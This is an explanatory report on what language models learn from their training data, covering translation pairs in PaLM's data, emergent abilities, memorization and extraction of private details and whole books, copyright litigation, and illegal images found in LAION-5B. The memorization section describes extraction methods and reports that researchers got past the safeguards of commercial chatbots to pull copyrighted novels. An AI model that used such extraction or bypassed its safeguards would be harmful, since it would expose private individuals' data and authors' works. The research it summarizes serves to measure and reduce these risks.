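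To measure what the pairs contributed, Briakou and colleagues trained smaller versions of PaLM with and without them. They replaced the training examples that contained translations, about 0.5 per cent of the total, with other text that mixed two languages. The scores below are for translating French, German, Spanish and Italian into English.

| Parameters | Examples in the prompt | BLEU, all data | BLEU, translations removed |
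|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | none | 12.5 | 5.1 |
| 1 billion | five | 14.8 | 8.9 |
| 8 billion | none | 24.0 | 22.2 |
| 8 billion | five | 30.4 | 27.4 |

The small model lost more than half its score without examples, while the larger one lost less than a tenth. The team did not repeat the experiment at PaLM's full size, but the trend suggests that a very large model depends less on finished translations. When the team removed nearly all foreign text, the larger model still scored 17.3 without examples. It could translate only from languages written in the Latin alphabet, perhaps because the filter had missed some passages and some words resemble English ones.

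The same research found an ability that earlier tests had missed. The standard prompt labels the languages in English, as in "French:", but the training text often used a language's own name, as in "Français:". Using native labels raised PaLM's average score for translating out of English, with no examples given, from 31 to 45 on chrF, another measure of translation quality. This was mainly because PaLM wrote in the correct language 97 per cent of the time with the native labels, up from 69 per cent with the English ones.

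The amount of text mattered, because languages with more text also had more translations, with a correlation of 0.94. A collection with the same make-up but a thousand times smaller would have held about 30,000 translation pairs instead of 30 million. Someone reading only 3,000 random passages would have found about ten that contained a translation, but would have needed a reason to look. GPT-3's training text came from similar sources, so it probably contained translations too, though this study examined only PaLM's.

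### What kind of data teaches learning from examples

In-context learning is harder to trace to particular passages. In *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022) looked instead at general properties of the data. They noticed that text differs from the tidy datasets used in most machine learning. Words come in clusters. A rare name may appear five times on one page and then not again for a million pages. Most words are rare, and many words change meaning depending on the passage.

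They built artificial data in which they could vary these properties one at a time. It consisted of about 1,600 different handwritten characters from many alphabets, each labelled with a number. They gave a small transformer, the type of network behind GPT-3, eight characters with their labels and trained it to predict the label of a ninth. It could do this by storing the label of every character in its parameters, or by finding the same character among the eight and copying its label. To find out which it had learned, they tested it on two characters that were not in its training data. It was given four examples of each, with one character labelled 0 and the other 1 at random. Stored labels could not help with this test, so a model that had not learned to use the examples would be right half the time.

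The transformer learned to use the examples only when the data had both clusters and many rare characters. Raising the number of different characters from 100 to 1,600 improved this ability, and so did giving a character different labels in different sequences. Both changes made the model worse at storing labels. It did well at both only when a few characters were very common and most were rare, in about the proportions found in natural languages. Recurrent networks, an older design, did not learn to use the examples when trained on the same data.

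These results suggest that the make-up of the data matters more than its quantity. When Chan and colleagues increased the number of characters, each one appeared less often. A bigger web crawl does contain more rare words and names, so quantity may help indirectly. However, the experiment used small networks and pictures, and language models may also have learned the skill from other features of text, such as the lists of questions and answers that make up many web pages.

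### Whether the jumps are real

Wei and colleagues call an ability, such as three-digit addition, emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extending the trend from smaller models. They list dozens of cases in which scores stayed near chance over a wide range of model sizes and then rose.

Even a model's builders can badly misjudge why it fails. On a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, GPT-3 did no better than chance at any size. Its developers, Brown and colleagues, suspected that its basic design was the cause and suggested trying another. But PaLM, with essentially the same design, rose above chance when Google increased its size from 62 to 540 billion parameters.

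In 2023 Schaeffer and colleagues objected that the jumps might come from the way researchers keep score. According to the summary in *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), they showed that sharp jumps in accuracy can turn into smooth curves when researchers measure the probability of the correct tokens instead. The reason is a matter of arithmetic. Suppose that an answer has *k* tokens, that it counts only if all of them are right, and that the model gets each one right with probability *p*, independently of the others. With *L* for the loss per token, which is minus the logarithm of *p*, the expected score is

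$$\text{score} = p^k = e^{-kL}$$

Now imagine that every tenfold increase in model size halves the loss on these tokens. For an answer of ten tokens, the formula gives these scores:

| Relative model size | Loss per token | Chance of each token being right | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6 | 20% | under 0.01% |
| 10 | 0.8 | 45% | 0.03% |
| 100 | 0.4 | 67% | 2% |
| 1,000 | 0.2 | 82% | 14% |
| 10,000 | 0.1 | 90% | 37% |
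| 100,000 | 0.05 | 95% | 61% |

The chance of getting a token right rises steadily from the first row, but someone who looked only at the last column would see almost nothing for the first hundredfold increase and then a sudden ability.

The same arithmetic gives a rough estimate of GPT-3's accuracy per digit. If every sum had a three-digit answer and the digits were independent, a score of 1 per cent would mean getting 22 per cent of the digits right, a score of 8 per cent would mean 43 per cent, and a score of 80 per cent would mean 93 per cent. Accuracy per digit would then have risen considerably, but much more steadily than the scores. The assumption of independence is doubtful, because a model that has learned to carry will tend to get several digits right together.

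Wei and colleagues had partly anticipated the objection. They measured the loss on six of their emergent tasks and found that it improved even among small models whose accuracy was still near chance. But they argued that all-or-nothing scoring could not be the whole explanation, because jumps also occur on multiple-choice tests, which require only a single choice. Multiple-choice scoring can also turn steady improvement into a jump, however. If the probability of the right option rises steadily from 20 to 40 per cent while a wrong option stays at 35, the model's choice switches from wrong to right as the probability passes 35.

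They also pointed out that the smoother measure did not let them predict the model size at which accuracy would rise sharply. This seems the more serious difficulty. A customer who needs a correct total has no use for one with two digits out of three right, so the late jump in accuracy is real for users, although Schaeffer and colleagues are right that it need not reflect a sudden change inside the model. A smoother measure could have given early warning of GPT-3's arithmetic, but only to someone who had already thought to test arithmetic.

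### Predicting scores from the loss

Developers would like to forecast scores on particular tasks as reliably as they forecast the loss. One common method is to train small models, plot their scores against a transformed version of the loss, and extend a straight line to the loss expected of a larger model. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) checked how often such a line fits, using 46 tasks from an earlier study, many of them standard benchmarks. They found a close fit for only 18, or 39 per cent. On the other 28, as the loss improved, scores either got worse, changed direction, were very noisy, jumped late or showed no trend.

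A good fit in one laboratory did not guarantee one in another. Two groups tested models on some of the same tasks, including a multiple-choice test of common sense. Scores on that test rose and fell in one group's results but followed a clean line in the other's. The groups had set up the test differently, for example in the number of answer choices. The text used to measure the loss also mattered. On a reading test, which of two training collections looked better depended on whether Lourie and colleagues measured the loss on web pages or on program code.

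The 39 per cent figure comes from one set of experiments and will not hold everywhere. In one case, a trend seemed to be missing only because the models' losses were too similar to reveal it. Lourie and colleagues expect that better techniques may overcome some of the difficulties. They also accept Schaeffer and colleagues' argument that changing the scoring can remove some jumps, but they cite work from 2025 in which other jumps stayed "stubbornly emergent". *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) also concludes that well-chosen measures reduce the irregularity without removing it.

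More hopefully, several groups have found that two models with the same loss tend to have similar abilities, even if one reached that loss with more parameters and the other with more text. *Small-Scale Experiments* reports a result by Mayilvahanan and colleagues that the relation between loss and ability holds as long as the pretraining data stays the same, even across changes in model size, design and tokenizer. If so, a smaller model than GPT-3 might have learned to add with more of the same text. But a developer who changes the mix of text can't rely on the old relation. The small versions of PaLM showed that even a slight change in the mix can matter a great deal.

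## Language models that reproduce their training text

A language model has memorized a passage if training stored it in the parameters and someone can later recover it. Extraction means getting the model to output the passage word for word or nearly so. Some memorization is useful, since a model has to spell words correctly and should quote famous poems accurately. But developers did not intend their models to store private individuals' phone numbers or entire novels. Until about 2020, many developers thought that training on a huge dataset, often in a single pass, would prevent this.

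### Why a single pass seemed safe

Researchers associated memorization with overfitting, in which a model predicts its training data much better than new data of the same kind. Overfitting typically happens when a model trains on a small dataset many times. Large language models often train on their data only once, and their loss on that data is then nearly the same as their loss on text left out of training. Researchers reasoned that if a model had memorized its training text, its loss on that text would be clearly lower.

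*Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2020) showed that a language model can memorize a few passages with almost no change in its average loss. The same can happen when a model learns a new skill such as addition. If GPT-2 had learned 1,000 passages of 256 tokens so well that their loss fell from 2 to 0, the average over its whole training text would have fallen by only about 0.00005.

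To find text that GPT-2 had memorized, researchers generated 600,000 samples with the model and looked for ones to which it assigned a surprisingly high probability. The model also assigned high probability to dull text, such as one phrase repeated over and over, so the researchers compared GPT-2 with a second predictor, such as a smaller model or an ordinary file-compression program. A compression program can easily shorten a repeated phrase, but not a string of random characters. If GPT-2 predicts such a string well, the string was probably in its training data. The researchers picked 1,800 candidates and found that GPT-2 had memorized 604 of them, after searching for them on the web and having OpenAI check them against the training data.

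Much of the reproduced text was harmless, such as news headlines and software licences. But 46 samples named people who were not in the news, and 32 contained contact details, half of them for private individuals. One gave a person's full name, address, email address, phone number and fax number. Another contained the usernames of six people from an online chat that appeared in a single training document.

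OpenAI trained GPT-2 on about 12 passes through its data, which makes the model an imperfect test of the single-pass theory. Text can also repeat within a document. The team found nine random strings that each appeared in only one document, but between 10 and 311 times within it. Another document contained a list of web links, some of them repeated. The full-sized GPT-2 reproduced every link that appeared at least 33 times, or about 400 times over the 12 passes. A medium-sized version reproduced fewer of these links, and the smallest reproduced none.

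### Model size, repetition and the length of the prompt

*Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini, Lee and colleagues, 2022) later tested the GPT-Neo family of models, which have between 125 million and 6 billion parameters and were all trained on the Pile, a public 825-gigabyte dataset. The researchers gave a model the beginning of a training passage and checked whether its most probable continuation matched the next 50 tokens exactly.

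Memorization grew steadily with the size of the model, the number of times a passage appeared in the training data, and the length of the prompt. A tenfold increase in model size added 19 percentage points to the share of passages a model could complete. The largest model completed 33 per cent of the passages after a prompt of 50 tokens and 65 per cent after one of 450. These percentages are high because the team deliberately included many repeated passages in the sample. The team estimated that the largest model had memorized at least 1 per cent of the Pile as a whole, or about 8 gigabytes of text if every copy of a repeated passage is counted.

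A larger model might complete more passages because it is better at guessing how text continues. To check this, researchers gave the same prompts to GPT-2, which OpenAI had trained on different web text. GPT-2 completed about 6 per cent of the passages, mostly number sequences and common phrases. A GPT-Neo model of similar size completed 40 per cent, so most of its success must have come from memorization.

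The Pile results show that repetition matters, but a single pass over a collection can still expose a model to the same passage many times. In *Positional Fragility in LLMs*, Xu, Solergibert i Llaquet and colleagues (2025) separated the number of passes from the number of exposures. They trained models in a single pass over 83 billion tokens that included excerpts from old books. Groups of 500 excerpts appeared between 1 and 128 times. The team gave each model the first 50 tokens of an excerpt. The table shows the length in tokens of the longest exact continuation each model produced and, in brackets, the number of excerpts for which it reached that length.

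| Parameters | 8 appearances | 16 appearances | 32 appearances | 64 appearances | 128 appearances |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | none | 50 (1) | 3,000 (1) | 5,000 (1) | 7,000 (1) |
| 3 billion | none | 500 (4) | 7,000 (1) | 7,000 (3) | 8,000 (3) |
| 8 billion | 50 (2) | 5,000 (2) | 8,000 (46) | 8,000 (131) | 8,000 (248) |

No model reproduced 50 tokens from an excerpt that had appeared fewer than eight times. The developers' belief was therefore partly right, since models rarely reproduce a passage word for word if it appears only once or twice in their training data. But the web repeats so much text that a single pass can include the same passage dozens of times. The largest model reproduced 8,000 tokens, or roughly 6,000 words, from almost half of the excerpts that had appeared 128 times.

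Extraction also depends heavily on the prompt. Xu and colleagues found that recall fell sharply if the prompt began a little way into an excerpt instead of at its start. For the smaller models, a longer prompt from the start of the excerpt lowered recall. GPT-2 continued "3.14159" with 25 correct digits of pi, and "pi is 3.14159" with 799. A failed attempt at extraction is therefore weak evidence that a passage is not stored in the model, and most published figures for memorization are minimums.

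### The probability of reproducing a passage

Chatbots usually choose each token partly at random, so a model may reproduce a passage on one attempt and not on the next. The chance that it reproduces a passage exactly is the product of the probabilities of the passage's tokens, each calculated after the prompt and all the earlier tokens of the passage:

$$P(\text{passage}) = \prod_{t=1}^{k} p(x_t \mid \text{prompt}, x_1, \ldots, x_{t-1})$$

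Here *k* is the number of tokens in the passage. If a passage has 50 tokens and each has a probability of 0.99, the chance of getting the whole passage is 0.99<sup>50</sup>, or about 0.6. If each has a probability of 0.9, the chance falls to 0.9<sup>50</sup>, or about one in 200. At 0.12, roughly the typical probability at the upper end of the early scaling experiments, it is about one in 10<sup>46</sup>. Good general knowledge of English is not enough to give a whole passage a high probability, because most sentences could continue in several sensible ways.

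In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) used this calculation to measure how much of particular books a model had memorized. They counted a 50-token passage as memorized if its probability was at least 0.1 per cent, which corresponds to an average of about 87 per cent per token. To check that this threshold was strict enough, they tested it on books published after the models were trained. Apart from copyright notices and famous quotations, no passage came close to it. In one novel from 2025, the most probable passage had a probability below a ten-trillionth of one per cent.

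The probability that a model will reproduce a passage exactly does not include copies that differ by a comma or a word. For one passage from *The Great Gatsby*, a Llama model had a 14 per cent chance of producing the exact text, but at least a 36 per cent chance of producing it or one of two very similar versions. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, developed a way to add up the probabilities of such near copies with less computation. In a test on Wikipedia text with OLMo 2, an open model with 32 billion parameters, including near copies raised the share of passages that counted as extractable from 1.42 to 2.57 per cent.

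### Whole books

The 2025 study tested 14 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, on 200 books from Books3. Several developers had used this collection of nearly 200,000 pirated books for training. Moving through each book ten characters at a time, the researchers prompted a model with 50 tokens and calculated the probability that it would produce the next 50. This gave about 27,000 overlapping tests for *The Great Gatsby*.

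Most models had memorized little of most books. The main exception was Llama 3.1 70B, a Meta model with 70 billion parameters. It had memorized only about 0.6 per cent of randomly chosen passages from Books3, but nearly all of George Orwell's *1984* and of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*. The table compares the Harry Potter novel with *Sandman Slim*, by Richard Kadrey, one of the authors who sued Meta. It shows how much of each book lies in passages that a model would reproduce with at least the given probability.

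| Model | Book | At least 1% | At least 10% | At least 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Harry Potter* | 90.9% | 75.4% | 43.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.4% | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Harry Potter* | 25.5% | 15.0% | 4.4% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Pythia 12B | *Harry Potter* | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Pythia 12B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.3% |

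These figures come from thousands of separate prompts, each containing part of the book, so they do not prove that anyone could extract the whole book at once. Cooper and colleagues therefore gave Llama 3.1 70B only the first few words of the Harry Potter novel and let it continue from its own output. The model generated nearly the entire novel, apart from the chapter headings, which they inserted where it would have stopped. The result scored 0.992 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. They call this an extreme case that does not represent most of the books they tested.

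Popular books were usually the most heavily memorized, probably because the web contains many copies and quotations of them. But popularity and model size cannot explain all the variation. Llama 3.1 70B had memorized about 49 per cent of *The Alchemist*, while models of similar size from DeepSeek and Alibaba had memorized about 4 and 6 per cent. The developers' choices about which data to use, and how often to repeat it, must explain much of this difference.

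Commercial chatbots have safeguards meant to stop them from reproducing copyrighted text. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tested four such systems in August and September 2025. The only text they supplied from each book was a short piece of its opening. They then measured how much of the book appeared in the output, counting only passages of at least 100 words that matched nearly word for word and in the right order. For *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, the share was 95.8 per cent with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8 per cent with Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3 per cent with Grok 3 and 4.0 per cent with GPT-4.1. With Claude and GPT-4.1, the researchers first had to overcome the safeguards.

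The team used different settings for each system and reported single runs, so the four figures cannot be used to rank the systems. GPT-4.1 refused to continue after the first chapter, so its low figure does not measure how much of the book is stored in its parameters. The Harry Potter result is far from typical. Most of the experiments with eleven copyrighted books yielded 10 per cent or less, even though the team mostly chose books that Llama 3.1 70B was known to have memorized. As a check, the team also tried to extract a novel published on 31 July 2025, too late for any of the four systems to have trained on it, and could not.

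### What a larger collection changes

Comparisons between existing models cannot isolate the effect of the amount of training data, because their developers also changed other things. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) ran a controlled experiment, training models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on either 100 billion or 500 billion tokens of web text. They inserted the same extra material into both collections up to 256 times. This material included book passages, biographies and test questions, which can inflate a model's benchmark scores if it memorizes them. For comparison, they also trained matching models without the insertions and kept some of the material out of training altogether.

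On nearly all the tests, the 8-billion-parameter model memorized the inserted material less when the whole collection was larger. Both collections contained the same number of copies, but these made up 0.08 per cent of the smaller one and only 0.016 per cent of the larger. A likely reason for the weaker memorization is that training on each copy shifts the parameters towards reproducing the passage, and training on the text that follows shifts them away. With five times as much other text, the copies are on average five times as far apart, so the model loses more of the passage between copies. Wei and colleagues call this dilution. Increasing model size had the opposite effect, and the 8-billion-parameter models memorized passages after fewer repetitions than the 1-billion-parameter models did.

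Because of dilution, a large dataset gives some protection, as developers had thought, but only if the number of copies of a text stays the same. When a developer collects five times as much of the web, a phone number from one obscure page will probably not appear on many more pages. Text from a famous novel probably will, because the additional pages include more quotations and pirated copies. If the copies also increase fivefold, their share of the dataset does not change.

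The Llama models suggest that other factors can easily outweigh dilution. Meta trained Llama 3 on about seven times as much text as Llama 2, yet Cooper and colleagues found that newer Llama models typically memorized more of particular books than older ones of similar size. The larger collection may have contained more copies of those books, or Meta may have trained on some books several times. Either explanation is compatible with the Hubble results, but the comparison shows that developers cannot assume a larger collection will reduce memorization.

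A model trained on a larger collection can memorize a smaller share of it but more text in total. For example, a model that memorizes 1 per cent of 100 billion tokens stores 1 billion, while one that memorizes half a per cent of 500 billion stores 2.5 billion. Hubble tested the same inserted material in each collection, so its results show the risk to a given passage, not the total amount a model stores. Developers with more data also often train larger models, which increases memorization again. More data reduces memorization of a rare passage, does little for one that is copied more as the web grows, and may increase the number of passages at risk.

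### Removing duplicates and placing text early

If repetition is the main danger, the obvious remedy is to remove duplicates before training. There is good evidence for this, since models in the experiments on GPT-Neo and on old books rarely reproduced passages that had appeared only a few times. Removing duplicates also complements dilution, because it reduces the number of copies while a larger collection spaces out those that remain. Developers already remove duplicates to avoid wasting computation by training repeatedly on the same page.

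Removing duplicates does not prevent all memorization. OpenAI had removed duplicate documents from GPT-2's training data, but one remaining document repeated the same link 359 times. A program that discards only identical pages will also miss two editions of a novel, or a paragraph quoted in a thousand reviews. Microsoft's Phi 4, which was not trained on whole copyrighted books, still reproduced passages from the King James Bible and from a speech by Barack Obama, probably because so many pages quote them. Carlini and colleagues also found that models memorized some passages that had very few copies.

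A model can learn personal details even if no passage is repeated in its training text. The Hubble researchers trained some models on many differently worded versions of each biography, and the personal details could still be recovered. When prompted with only a person's name, the larger model trained on many versions revealed more details than one trained on exact copies. Comparing the wording of these biographies would not have identified them as duplicates. To prevent this, a developer would have to find and remove the personal details, and automatic filters inevitably miss some.

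Memorization also depends on when the text appears in training. Another part of the Hubble experiment inserted the sensitive text during only one quarter of training. When the text appeared in the first quarter, the finished model had not memorized it. When it appeared in the last quarter, the model memorized more than when the same text was spread throughout training. Hubble therefore recommends placing sensitive data early, so that later training can overwrite it.

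This measure requires few extra resources, but it has so far been shown to work only in models with 1 billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens. It also requires a developer to know which text is sensitive. A developer could simply delete a phone number, so ordering is most useful for material, such as books, that is valuable for training but that the model should not reproduce word for word. Current practice may do the opposite. The K2-Horizon team, for example, saved more carefully chosen material, including long documents, for a stage after the main pretraining. Xu and colleagues propose keeping sensitive passages away from the start of the stretch of text that the model processes at once. This greatly reduced extraction in their tests without harming general performance, but it also requires identifying the passages first.

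A stronger alternative is differential privacy, a training method that mathematically limits how much any one record can influence the model. It slows training and usually makes the model less accurate. Carlini and colleagues point out that it is also unclear what should count as one record on the web, where a person's contact details may appear on several pages.

### Privacy and the courts

Most of the personal details extracted from GPT-2 were already public, but publishing a phone number for a software project is different from having a chatbot give it to a stranger. The same concern applies to photographs of people in image collections. Removing a page from the web does not remove its text from a trained model, and GPT-2 could still reproduce some pages that their owners had taken down. European data protection law gives people the right to have personal data erased, but this right is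 hard to apply to a model because its billions of parameters do not store each person's details in a separate place. The practical risk depends heavily on what an attacker already knows. In the Hubble tests, an attacker who knew most of a biography could recover a missing detail almost every time if the model had trained on 16 copies of it, but an attacker who knew only the name succeeded much less often.

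Courts have to decide whether a model that has memorized a work is a copy of it. In *GEMA v. OpenAI*, brought by a German society that collects royalties for songwriters, a Munich court ruled in November 2025 that lyrics memorized in a model and lyrics it outputs can both be infringing copies. The ruling was under appeal in January 2026, according to Ahmed and colleagues. If courts elsewhere agree, every download of an open-weight model could count as distributing the books it has memorized. Cooper and colleagues note that American law allows damages of up to $150,000 per work, and that a court could order a model destroyed. Their results also help the defendants, because memorization varies so much between books that thousands of authors would have difficulty bringing a single claim about it.

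American cases have so far left much of this open. Two district courts ruled in 2025 that training on books can be fair use, a legal exception that allows some copying without permission, but the writers who sued had not shown that the models could output substantial parts of their books. One of the cases, *Bartz v. Anthropic*, led to a $1.5 billion settlement, approved in July 2026, over the company's use of pirated copies. The settlement does not decide whether a model can be an infringing copy or who is liable for what it outputs. *Doe v. GitHub*, which was before the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit in September 2026, concerned how exact a copy must be. Programmers had sued over a coding assistant under a law against removing authorship and licence information, and the trial judge had held that the law covered only identical copies. Models can omit such information when they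 reproduce code. GPT-2 output long stretches of code but almost never the accompanying notices. A rule that covers only identical text would also exclude many near copies, which made up about 45 per cent of the extractable passages in the Wikipedia test.

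## LAION-5B and the illegal images found in it

LAION-5B is a list of 5.85 billion links to images on the public web, each with a caption. LAION, a German non-profit, released it in 2022 so that researchers outside the largest companies could train models on images and text together. In December 2023, the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that some of the links led to child sexual abuse material. LAION withdrew the list and released a cleaned version eight months later.

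### How a matching model chose the images

An image on a web page can carry a short description called alt-text, which screen-reading software reads aloud to blind users. Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues (2022) describe in *LAION-5B* how they first collected about 50 billion images with alt-text from Common Crawl, a public web crawl.

Many captions on the web have little to do with the picture. To find the ones that fit, the team used CLIP, an OpenAI model that turns an image or a text into a vector. OpenAI had trained CLIP so that the vectors of an image and its caption point in similar directions. A program computed the cosine between the two vectors and dropped English pairs that scored below 0.28 and all other pairs that scored below 0.26. This removed about 90 per cent of the images. Of the pairs that remained, 2.32 billion had English captions, 2.26 billion had captions in other languages,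 and 1.27 billion had captions whose language the program could not identify, such as product names.

The cosine similarity measures how well a caption fits an image, not whether the image is lawful, so an illegal image with an accurate caption can pass. The team therefore used CLIP a second time to filter out illegal content, and gave every image a score for how likely it was to be sexually explicit. They kept the explicit images, about 3 per cent of the total, so that researchers could study them and users could decide for themselves whether to include them. They also warned that automatic filters would miss some harmful images. Checking every image by eye was not feasible, since a person looking at one image a second without a break would need about 185 years.

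LAION wanted an open counterpart to private collections such as the 400 million image-text pairs used to train CLIP. It recommended LAION-5B for academic research only and advised against using it in finished products without careful checks, but companies used it anyway. Stable Diffusion, a popular image generator whose parameters anyone can download, and Midjourney were both trained on parts of LAION-5B, according to Hong, Hutson and colleagues (2025) in *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems*. They also list Google's Imagen, but Google told the news site 404 Media that only the first Imagen model, which it never released, had used LAION data, and that the data came from LAION-400M, an earlier and smaller collection.

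### Early warnings

Outsiders found problems in LAION-400M within weeks of its release in 2021. For *Multimodal datasets*, Birhane, Prabhu and Kahembwe (2021) typed ordinary words into LAION's search page and often got pornography, especially for words connected with women, such as "Latina" and "aunty". The search software might have caused these results, so they also searched the captions directly. Of 37,769 captions containing "Latina", 28 per cent had a term such as "porn" or "sex" in the caption or the web address. LAION's safety labels marked fewer than a tenth of these as explicit and more than a third as unlikely to be explicit.

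The 28 per cent is probably too high, because the list of terms included "hot", which is also part of "photo". The team called for more sophisticated methods than string matching. The audit did not count illegal images, but it did show that explicit material was common around some ordinary words and that the safety label was unreliable.

LAION knew its data might include links to illegal images. 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse* (2023) quotes a public chat from 2021 in which LAION's lead engineer wrote that the team had tried to eliminate such links, but that "there's no guarantee all of them are out". In August 2022 someone reported a suspicious entry to Hugging Face, the site that distributed the dataset. Seven months later, an engineer who had worked on LAION-5B replied that the link was dead and the team had removed it. Nobody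 had yet measured the problem, partly because searching for such images is a crime in the United States, even for research.

### How the Stanford researchers counted

*Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (Thiel, 2023) established the scale of the problem. CSAM stands for child sexual abuse material. David Thiel, the observatory's chief technologist, had to count images that he could not lawfully look at. He explained his method in an interview, *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data* (Hendrix, 2023).

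His team started with the entries that LAION's own classifier had rated most likely to be explicit. They sent the links to PhotoDNA, a Microsoft service that compares each image's fingerprint with those of known abuse images. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection, which may lawfully view such material, then checked the matches. The team next used the CLIP vectors of confirmed images to find entries with similar vectors, which produced hundreds of thousands of new candidates for PhotoDNA.

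Fingerprint matching can find only images that someone has already identified. To look for others, the team ran a classifier made by Thorn, a child safety organization, and passed its highest-scoring results to the Canadian centre. Finally, they compared the fingerprints stored in the dataset with a list from the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children in the United States. These fingerprints match only if two files are identical, so this comparison would miss a resized copy.

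The researchers found 3,226 suspected images, and outside organizations confirmed 1,008 of them. The count is a minimum, because about 30 per cent of the links the team checked were dead, and images behind them may have been online when developers trained their models. Thiel told Hendrix his "gut feeling" was that the true number could be two to five times what they had found. The Register's *Study uncovers presence of CSAM in popular AI training dataset* (2023) reports that the team examined more than 32 million entries, about half a per cent of the collection. These were the entries most likely to be illegal, so multiplying the count by 200 would greatly overestimate the total.

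The effect of these images on Stable Diffusion is less certain than their presence in the dataset. Thiel's report notes that a model can combine what it learns from lawful adult material and from ordinary pictures of children. The illegal images probably had some further influence, but Thiel does not claim that it was large. Thiel is more concerned about images that appear several times, since repetition makes a model more likely to reproduce a particular victim's likeness.

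### Withdrawal and re-release

LAION took down its datasets on 19 December 2023, the day before the Stanford Internet Observatory's report came out. LAION later complained that it had first heard of the findings from a journalist, although Stanford had known of them for weeks or months. The Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* says its researchers had reported the links to the American and Canadian child protection centres, which could have the images removed at the source.

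LAION could not safely remove only the illegal links, because many people already had the old list and could have found those links by comparing it with the new one. For the new version, Re-LAION-5B, it therefore removed the illegal links together with about 65 million others that had a very high score for explicit content and suspicious words in the caption (LAION, 2024). A stricter version leaves out about 176 million entries. These removals account for only part of the drop from 5.85 to 5.53 billion pairs.

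To find the illegal links, LAION compared its data with more than 16 million fingerprints from the Canadian centre and Britain's Internet Watch Foundation, as well as a list from Thiel. LAION already had fingerprints of its own images, computed in early 2023 to guard against attackers who might swap harmful pictures into the dataset, so nobody there had to open a suspicious link. The comparison produced 2,236 matches, including the 1,008 images Stanford had confirmed.

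LAION calls 2,236 an upper bound, because many of the links were probably dead, and cites it to reject claims of "many thousands". But it is an upper bound only for images that the partner organizations already knew about in July 2024. Thiel's higher guess included images that no one had yet identified, which fingerprints cannot find, so the two estimates conflict less than they seem to.

The new version did not change models that developers had already trained on the old one. Thiel estimated there were probably thousands of models based on Stable Diffusion 1.5, many of them adapted to produce explicit images. Stability AI, the company behind the Stable Diffusion series, said it had trained its own models on a filtered part of LAION-5B and that another company, Runway, had released version 1.5. Runway removed that version from Hugging Face around the time of the re-release, according to PetaPixel's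 *Major AI Image Dataset is Back Online After Being Pulled Over CSAM* (2024), but it could not recall copies people had downloaded.

### Why a very good filter still fails

Suppose that one image in a million in a collection the size of LAION-5B is illegal. This is an invented rate, though it implies 5,850 illegal images, less than twice the number Stanford suspected. Suppose also that a filter catches 99 per cent of illegal images and wrongly removes only 0.1 per cent of lawful ones. With *N* images, an illegal share *p*, a detection rate *s* and a false alarm rate *f*, the two kinds of error are

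$$\text{illegal images left in} = N\,p\,(1-s), \qquad \text{lawful images removed} = N\,(1-p)\,f$$

| | Illegal images | Lawful images |
|---|---|---|
| Before filtering | 5,850 | about 5.85 billion |
| Removed | about 5,791 | about 5.85 million |
| Left in | about 59 | about 5.84 billion |

The filter leaves about 59 illegal images in the collection, and only about one in every thousand images it removes is illegal. A developer who deletes everything the filter flags loses only a thousandth of the collection, or 5.85 million images. The false alarms matter more if someone has to check each flagged image before reporting it to the police. At ten seconds an image, checking them all would take one person about eight years of full-time work. False alarms also matter if they are mostly one kind of picture, such as family or medical photographs, just as text filters remove a disproportionate share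 of text in African American English.

Fingerprint matching has almost no false alarms, but it misses every image that is not yet on a list. Thiel argues that LAION could have removed all the known images during the crawl if it had worked with a child safety organization from the start. LAION relied on CLIP and a set of keywords, including "underaged", a legal concept that an image model is unlikely to have learned. LAION now recommends that anyone building a dataset from the web use lists of known images. Developers would still need a classifier to find unknown images, and it would make the errors shown in the table.

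The size of a dataset matters even if the share of illegal images stays the same. If one image in a million is illegal, about nine in ten collections of 100,000 images would contain none, and a few people could check every image to make sure. A collection of several billion images is practically certain to contain some illegal ones.

### Whether larger collections have a higher share of hateful text

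A stronger claim is that scale raises the share of harmful content as well as the amount. The best-known evidence comes from *Into the LAION's Den* (Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues, 2023), which compared captions in LAION-400M with those in LAION-2B-en, the English part of LAION-5B. The researchers sampled 3.2 million captions from the smaller collection and 12.8 million from the larger. They used a program to estimate three probabilities for each caption: that it was hateful, that it was aggressive, and that it was aimed at a particular group. They counted a caption if any of the three was above 0.5.

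| Collection | Share of captions counted | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| LAION-400M | 0.298% | 0.292–0.304% |
| LAION-2B-en | 0.344% | 0.341–0.347% |

The paper's main finding is that hateful content rose by nearly 12 per cent. This figure is cautious because it compares the bottom of the estimated range for the larger collection with the top of the range for the smaller one. The central estimates differ by 15 per cent, or about one extra hateful caption in every 2,200.

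The samples were so large that chance can hardly explain the difference. Size alone should not explain it either, because random samples from the same source, put through the same filter, should contain about the same share of hateful text at any size. But LAION required a cosine of at least 0.30 for the smaller collection and only 0.28 for the larger one. Birhane and colleagues name this as a possible cause, and also suggest that LAION may have drawn more heavily on lower-quality parts of the web. There is also some doubt about their program, which gave a political headline about spending on illegal immigrants a 0.9 probability of being hateful.

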